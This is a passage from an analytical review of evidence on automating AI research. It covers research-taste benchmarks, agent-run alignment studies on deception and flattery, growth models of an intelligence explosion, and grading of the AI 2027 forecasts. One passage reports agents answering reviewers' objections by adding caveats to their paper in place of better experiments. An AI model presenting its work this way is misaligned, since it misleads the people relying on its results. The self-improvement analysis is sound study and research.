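A company also has to decide which projects get chips before it has any results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE*, using 135 AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

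The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of agents.

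The researchers' judgments are a weak standard for measuring models. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, and the benchmark leaves out most of the cases on which they couldn't agree. They had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each. One commenter in the forum thread on *TASTE* objected that the set-up offers too few resources for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right.

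Still, some of the models' choices were clearly mistakes. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. This looks more like a specific bias than a complete lack of judgement, and training might remove it.

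Models also approve too many unsound proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) includes 327 proposals that experts judged without seeing any results, and on average models approved about 65 per cent of the unsound ones. With harsher instructions, models caught about 85 per cent of the unsound proposals, but a combined measure of accuracy rose only from 48.7 to 56.6 per cent, so they must also have rejected many sound ones.

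Most tests of research ideas don't show what the rejected ideas would have achieved. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided this problem. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, and a separate agent attempted all of them, including those the models had ranked last. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' first choices were better than random picks, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. Agents can evidently propose many worthwhile experiments without being very good at ranking them.

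*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they generated with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. On this measure, a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. But expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, gave their lowest ratings to those with no human counterpart, so few of those can have been brilliant.

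Only one of these comparisons, from political economy, assesses the choice of question separately from the method. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This matches the distinction between strategic and tactical taste, though AI research may differ from political economy because progress on many of its questions can be measured numerically.

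### Agents that run whole projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* calls this weak-to-strong supervision. The strong model learns from the weak model's flawed answers, and the hope is that it ends up better than its teacher. The score is

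gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, two human researchers, who spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap, would have reached 64.6. The agents recovered 97 per cent, which would be 79.4.

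The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 worth of compute. The winning approach didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products, and good research taste includes avoiding ideas that work only on small models.

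*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and shared their results with each other. Each test took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they did more than raise a single score.

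For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could submit an idea only once and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison.

Another part of the study gives better evidence about research taste. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. The agents could drop the idea after a fair try, and all of them had read the same literature survey, so they may have ended up with similar approaches regardless of where they started. At least in this kind of work, an experienced researcher's first idea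 seems to add little when an agent can try 150 of its own.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. One model helped to train a stronger one, which is a small piece of recursive self-improvement, but people chose the goal and the agent could change only the training data.

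Agents did far worse when nobody gave them a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

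In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of doing better experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

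Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and, having spent months on a question, may have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting rapid self-improvement, and recruited collaborators with other views. A second model in different agent software failed in the same ways, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

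Chan and colleagues mention a more favourable case, in which an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But a workshop is easier to get into than the main conference, and its reviewers may know much less about the question than the authors who graded the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

### Why the results diverge

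The AI systems did best when they could see a score and try again, or when they had trained on the outcomes of similar decisions.

| Study | Score visible during the work? | Attempts | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Yes | As many as fit into 40 chip-hours | Better |
| Anthropic, weak supervision | Yes | 800 agent-hours | Better |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | About 150 methods | Better, but people had one try |
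| Wen and colleagues | No, but trained on past outcomes | One | Better |
| Baig and colleagues | No | One | Worse |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No | Six days | Worse |

The last row shows that time alone isn't enough. The agents had six days but no reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer to an answer, and they trusted their own poor tests.

An agent that tries many ideas can easily seem to have good judgement about which ones to try. Suppose that each of an agent's ideas has a 2 per cent chance of beating a target, while an expert's idea has a 20 per cent chance. With one try each, the expert is ten times as likely to succeed. But if the agent can make 150 independent tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts are less independent than this. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery used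 the same basic kind of training.

Trying many versions works when a test takes half an hour on one chip, but not when it takes thousands of chips for a week. A company can't try 150 versions of its largest training run, so near the frontier the expert's 20 per cent would matter far more than the agent's ability to keep running tests. This objection applies less to Jaffe and Sherburn's result, because people and models had the same budget of chip-hours, but the experiments in that study were small too.

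The human side of the comparisons varies as much as the AI side. Anthropic's next-step test used moments when people had gone wrong, and Wen and colleagues' experts spent nine minutes on a problem they would normally study for days. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to read the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and counted only the best attempt on each task. Theirs is the most demanding of the three human baselines, so the models' lead over it deserves the most weight.

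### Is taste another trainable skill?

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that AI systems lack at first and then learn, as happened with explaining jokes. Wen and colleagues' results support this, since training on only 6,000 examples raised forecasting accuracy from 52 to 77 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models with similar training could match or beat frontier models at such forecasts, though it did not show that the forecasts lead to better research.

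AI companies have a lot of material for such training. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) collected more than 2,600 records of experiments that had used over 171,000 H100-hours. With lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, models ranked untried changes more accurately, and the best improvement they found with a fixed number of experiments was 15.8 per cent larger. These lessons could help more than switching to a different model. A frontier company has its own records, including unpublished failures, so its internal models may acquire taste that doesn't show up in public tests of ordinary models.

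All of this training relies on knowing which choice turned out better. A company can compare two training methods by running both, but it may take years to learn how a research programme turned out, and the company never learns what the alternative would have achieved. The available substitutes are poor. *TastyBench* used the rate at which papers gather citations, but found that models predicted it badly and suggests that it is a flawed measure. Expert opinion isn't much better if researchers agree only 53 per cent of the time. So there is good reason to expect tactical taste to keep improving, but much less evidence that the same methods will teach models to choose problems.

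Forecasts can depend heavily on how fast research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent rate of improvement they measured into the AI Futures Project's model and kept Kokotajlo's settings for everything else. The probability that better taste alone would make research accelerate faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that skill at choosing problems, which they did not measure, improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. They call it a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

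Anthropic also argues that choosing problems may matter less than people think. It says that big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But rare ideas can still account for much of the progress, as the transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. A company that excelled at everything else but kept the older design would have fallen far behind.

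*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that agents will speed up progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but that raising measurable scores is unlikely to lead to explosive progress. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly argues that agents can take over safety research tasks with a measurable score, but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising and why.

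Anthropic expects large gains even if Claude never learns to choose problems, because setting directions makes up only a single-digit percentage of the work and people could concentrate on that. If the share is 5 per cent and agents do the rest instantly, each researcher could produce at most 20 times as much under Amdahl's law. By Greenblatt's formula, with no extra compute for experiments, this would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast. That is far short of the multipliers in AI 2027's last stages, so the dispute over who chooses the problems matters more for an explosion than for a severalfold acceleration. The share may also rise above 5 per cent, because Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which leaves people with more choices to make.

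## Would fully automated research keep accelerating or fade?

Past software progress suggests that fully automated AI research would accelerate for a while, but most estimates are also compatible with progress that fades. The evidence on whether acceleration would continue, the fifth premise of a rapid takeoff, comes from economic models and from data that mostly predate coding agents.

### The feedback equation

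Most of the models start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the overall quality of a company's software, meaning its algorithms, data and code, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it.

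While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation it grows with the software, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^λ through the larger workforce and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, every doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

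### Estimates from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If efficiency doubled twice while effort doubled once, r is about 2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90 per cent intervals are wide, running from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield.

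Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but that is the field that matters most here. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates, including 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and 0.83 for computer chess.

Ho and Whitfill consider the data behind this debate less reliable than most people realise. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses progress from neighbouring fields. Some of the gains may also have depended on growing computing power, in which case r would be lower if the stock of chips were fixed.

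Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better software for using tools. Simply counting automated researchers would also miss the value of greater ability. Chan and colleagues point out that a more capable AI may be worth more than any number of weaker ones, just as a crowd of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a genius.

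### How quickly the pace could rise

Chan and colleagues average across the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39), and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take

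4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times today's pace. Two months later the equation reaches infinity, so it must stop describing reality before that point.

The result depends heavily on r. The table below keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes only λ.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards compared with the start |
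|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115 per cent | 76 months | 0.28 times |
| 1.0 | 100 per cent | 41 months | 1 times |
| 1.2 | 87 per cent | 25 months | 3.5 times |
| 1.39 | 76 per cent | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.9 | 53 per cent | 10 months | about 290 times |

All three of Ho and Whitfill's intervals include the values from 1.2 to 1.9, and all but the one for language models include 0.8 and 1.0. The same evidence is therefore consistent with both a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half and a slowdown to less than a third of today's pace.

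A λ of 1.40 is also hard to accept, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. Historical data determine the ratio of the exponents better than either exponent alone. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17.

The example also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. If that compute stays fixed and labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, r falls from 1.39 to about 0.76, and research slows down.

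Even then, progress could be very fast for a while, because r determines only whether the pace rises or falls after automation, not how fast automated research starts. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AIs cost no more to run than today's models. Their 17-month example starts from today's pace and doesn't include a jump from this added labor.

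If r is below 1, a self-sustaining explosion is ruled out, but a dangerous burst of progress is still possible. Suppose full automation immediately made progress ten times as fast, but r was only 0.8. The pace would fall with every doubling, yet it would take a little over two years to return to today's level. By then the company would have made more than six years' worth of progress at today's pace.

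Whatever r is now, the burst must eventually end, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before r falls below 1.

### Could the feedback sustain itself before full automation?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Agents don't have to do all the research for this to happen. It is enough that each improvement in AI adds so much to research that the next improvement comes faster. In their model the condition is

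return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a unit of algorithmic progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Judging by past models, such a gain adds about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The remaining term, the increase in research effort from each point, then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

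Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive. Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, as they reported in a survey, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point. To meet the threshold, they would have had to become roughly eleven times as productive.

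The true figure was probably lower than 9 per cent, because staff tend to overstate their gains and labour is only one of the inputs to research. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would give about 6 per cent. Hua also found little gain from newer models in ordinary programming.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

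The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate of algorithmic progress that they cite is tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. With the growth of 2.5-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for the initial training of large models, the threshold rises to 18 per cent.

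A feedback loop that passes the threshold can also weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because agents will improve some parts of AI development much more than others. For example, if a program already uses half of what the hardware can deliver, perfect optimisation only doubles its speed. After that, progress depends on parts of the work where agents help less, such as inventing new network designs.

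The acceleration could also stay narrow. Agents might rapidly get better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, the skills that automated AI research needs, while their ability to do most other jobs improved at the old pace. AI research would then speed up sharply without producing the general superintelligence described in AI 2027, at least until some discovery extended the gains to other work.

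### Tasks that stay hard to automate

A few tasks that only people can do might hold back everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years.

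Their model includes sources of growth besides software. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research, so the result is only indirect evidence for a software-driven intelligence explosion. The result also depends on how quickly the hard tasks are automated, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks those are or how much they would hold research back.

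Tadepalli gives outsiders a way to estimate the speed of automation. He separates two kinds of progress that r combines, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, so the automated workforce doesn't grow. In his model, an explosion requires a return above 1 for each.

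He calculates the return for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at tasks it can already do, while the research staff of frontier companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 1.07 times the second, which only just meets the condition.

He measures capability by METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

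Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure is close to one half mostly because the growth of efficiency is so poorly known. When efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth, none of the simulations led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent when it was in the fastest fifth.

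The estimate for capability looks too high. METR's time horizon doubled about four times between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. If each doubling had automated 60 per cent of the remaining human work, less than 3 per cent of it would have remained by April 2026. Yet Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work that August, according to the company's index. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and an AI that succeeds at a task half the time has not fully automated it. If the true return for capability is less than a third of Tadepalli's figure, capability becomes the bottleneck instead.

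His model also represents superhuman research taste only as a gain in efficiency and leaves out compute for experiments, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting.

### Delays between generations

The basic equation assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, a company has to develop and train a new model before the model can do any research, and the largest training runs take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time one such cycle takes the "generation time".

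The generation time decides whether growth can become infinite. Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

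If each generation takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, so the year's total improvement is finite however large each step is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, with the percentage gain rising from one generation to the next. Ord argues that this is the normal outcome once a model includes delays, and that growth towards infinity in a finite time needs generation times that shrink rapidly towards zero.

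Delays would slow progress well before the point where it would become infinite. If the automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' example received improved software only once every three months, software would improve by about 40 per cent in the first quarter, 46 per cent in the second and 54 per cent in the third. The tenfold pace would arrive after about 27 months instead of 17. A company and its regulators would have about ten more months, but this would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense that years of progress would arrive in months.

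Companies can shorten the delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. An agent can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but Ord expects that it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would first speed up as machines replaced people and generations became shorter. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would settle into fast but steady exponential growth, then level off as AI approached some limit of its hardware, algorithms or data. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

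Ord also shows that measuring r over a few years can't settle whether research would keep accelerating, because r can later rise or fall past 1. When r is near 1, small measurement errors completely change the forecast, and measurements of AI capability are rough. He treats a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and wants researchers to also study how r is changing and how short generations can become.

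Whether progress appears steady or accelerating also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might not be a superintelligence, because it might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas.

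### How many researchers can work at once?

Twenty million automated researchers are useful only if there is enough separate work for them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the standard equation puts no limit on how much progress researchers can make by working in parallel. In that equation, when λ is below 1, each additional researcher adds less, but a large enough workforce can still produce any amount of progress in ten minutes. Real research has steps that must happen in order, because an experiment has to finish before anyone can use its result to design the next.

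Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. This is whatever lets researchers divide work and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them. He distinguishes these cases in describing what happens after automation.

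| How fast coordination improves | Result if r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the workforce grows | The explosion goes ahead as in the standard model |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than the technology itself | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Research gets faster, but the pace doesn't keep rising |

If r is below 1, returns are too low for progress on fixed inputs to explode in any of the three cases, even with better coordination.

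Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But copies also tend to have the same ideas, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' safety study did. Companies may eventually learn to train AIs that think differently from each other, and a team of those AIs could be more varied than a human team.

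Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects to forecasts of its timing, which rely on an equation that nobody has tested with a workforce growing this fast. Chan and colleagues similarly note that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

### Running out of data

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

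Companies have avoided this problem in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning, which also suits the parts of AI research where an agent can quickly test a change. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to limit what the feedback loop produces than to stop it. In biology, for example, an AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. This is one way Cunningham and colleagues' narrow acceleration could happen.

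### What coding agents have measured

Coding agents have provided evidence on how much AI adds to research, but almost none on the exponents that determine whether automated research would keep accelerating or fade.

| Quantity | Evidence from coding agents |
|---|---|
| Gain in research effort from a better model | Some, from surveys and counts of code, but no controlled test on frontier research |
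| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Some, from time horizons and Anthropic's index, but little on the hardest tasks |
| Compute spent on running agents as researchers | Growth at one company, but not the amount |
| Benefit of adding more researchers at once (λ) | Almost none |
| How quickly ideas become harder to find (β) | None that separates it from changes in research effort |
| Growth in efficiency on fixed tasks | None, because the estimates come from prices and training records |
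| Shortest possible generation time | None |
| Limit on useful parallel work | Only hints, such as agents repeating each other's ideas |

The third row refers to OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a sign that agents have become much more valuable, but nobody can tell how much research labour the increase added without knowing how large the share is.

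The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic isn't enough to determine r either, because agents may have added a lot of effort with low returns or less effort with high returns. Only Anthropic has the spending data that could be used to distinguish these cases. Ord also wants data on generation times for both initial training and reinforcement learning, and he thinks governments could require companies to report it.

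Agents could also be experimental subjects. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as training a small language model with less compute, for a fixed period. If a thousand agents made little more progress than a hundred, that would show a limit to parallel work, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how easily that limit can be raised. Running the groups for longer would show how quickly the good ideas run out. This experiment was never possible with human research teams, which couldn't be assembled in such different sizes for one problem, but a company that already runs thousands of agents could do it now.

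## How did the forecasts fare, and why do informed people still disagree?

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) and found that AI progress had moved at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed the scenario described. The group pushed back its forecasts for full coding automation in 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026. This good score is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the dramatic part of the scenario only begins in 2027.

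### Turning the scenario into a scorecard

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the first grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They averaged within categories before averaging across them, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute and would otherwise have dominated. The result was between 58 and 66 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they summarise as roughly 65. Without grouping by category, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84.

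A pace can be converted into a new date:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the scenario − April 2025) / pace

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. When they include that slowdown, their model's estimate for the takeoff is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

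The coding forecasts had mixed results. AI 2027 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80 per cent time horizon did much better, growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' old model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the curve the forecasters originally published contained an error, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted.

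Even the better of these two grades may not last. The typical run reaches an 80 per cent horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The longest that METR has measured is 3.1 hours, for the April version of Claude Mythos Preview. To reach three weeks from there by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks, much faster than any trend METR has found. Newer models have presumably narrowed the gap, but METR has few tasks long enough to measure by how much, so this prediction may never be graded properly.

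By August the overall pace had risen from about 65 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent. It rose partly because the group stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench.

### The 17 per cent for research speedup

In February the lowest grade for any forecast about research automation was 17 per cent, for how much AI speeds up AI companies' work on algorithms. This figure depends heavily on where the measurement starts, so it does not necessarily mean that AI gave researchers 17 per cent of the predicted help.

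The share of predicted progress that has occurred depends on the starting level used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario has AI making research 20 per cent faster in April 2025 and 50 per cent faster by early 2026, while the real speedup grows from 5 to 25 per cent. Progress is 5 of the 30 predicted points, or 17 per cent, if measured from the scenario's starting level, and 20 of the 30, or 67 per cent, if measured from the true one. Something similar happened in the grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025 so much that their new estimate for the end of the year was close to their old one for the beginning.

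One reason for the revision was METR's randomised trial, which came out after AI 2027, as one of the forecast's authors noted on the AI Futures Project blog. The low grade therefore reflects a mistake about how useful AI already was, but it is poor evidence that the usefulness grew much more slowly than expected. The grade also compares two of the authors' own estimates, because nobody can observe the speedup directly.

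METR's November estimate for Anthropic could raise this grade a lot. AI 2027 predicts that AI will make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. By Greenblatt's formula, METR's central estimate implies about 2.1 times, slightly ahead of schedule. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains part of the speedup, AI labour alone accounts for about 1.6 times, and METR's low case implies 1.4. The scenario's most important number may be roughly on schedule at one company, but the evidence is too imprecise to tell.

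### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind AI 2027. The new model's forecast for full coding automation was about three to five years later than the old one's, largely because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Most of the shift came from better modelling rather than from disappointing results during the year.

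Newspapers reported the revised AI 2027 forecasts as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several articles had compared the old most likely year with a new median. But the medians had also moved considerably later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035.

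Three months later, both men reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their forecasts are now for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which is a slightly easier milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder.

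The forecasters had seen coding agents improve faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

A rough calculation shows how much these two changes matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes. Getting from there to three working years takes about 12 doublings, or 5.7 years at the old rate. The faster doubling time cuts this to 4.1 years, and the lower requirement cuts it further, to 3.6, which would mean autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier because in his model the doublings get shorter. People disagree strongly about that assumption, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that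 it can lead to vastly different predictions from the same data.

### Forecasting from uplift instead

In August the group added two other methods, partly because it isn't clear that any particular time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

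months remaining = D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift that marks the arrival of an automated coder, and D is the number of months U − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for U, 20 for U* and 5 months for D. The table shows the formula's results, counting from mid-August 2026, first with his values and then with one value changed at a time.

| Assumptions | Months remaining | Arrival |
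|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
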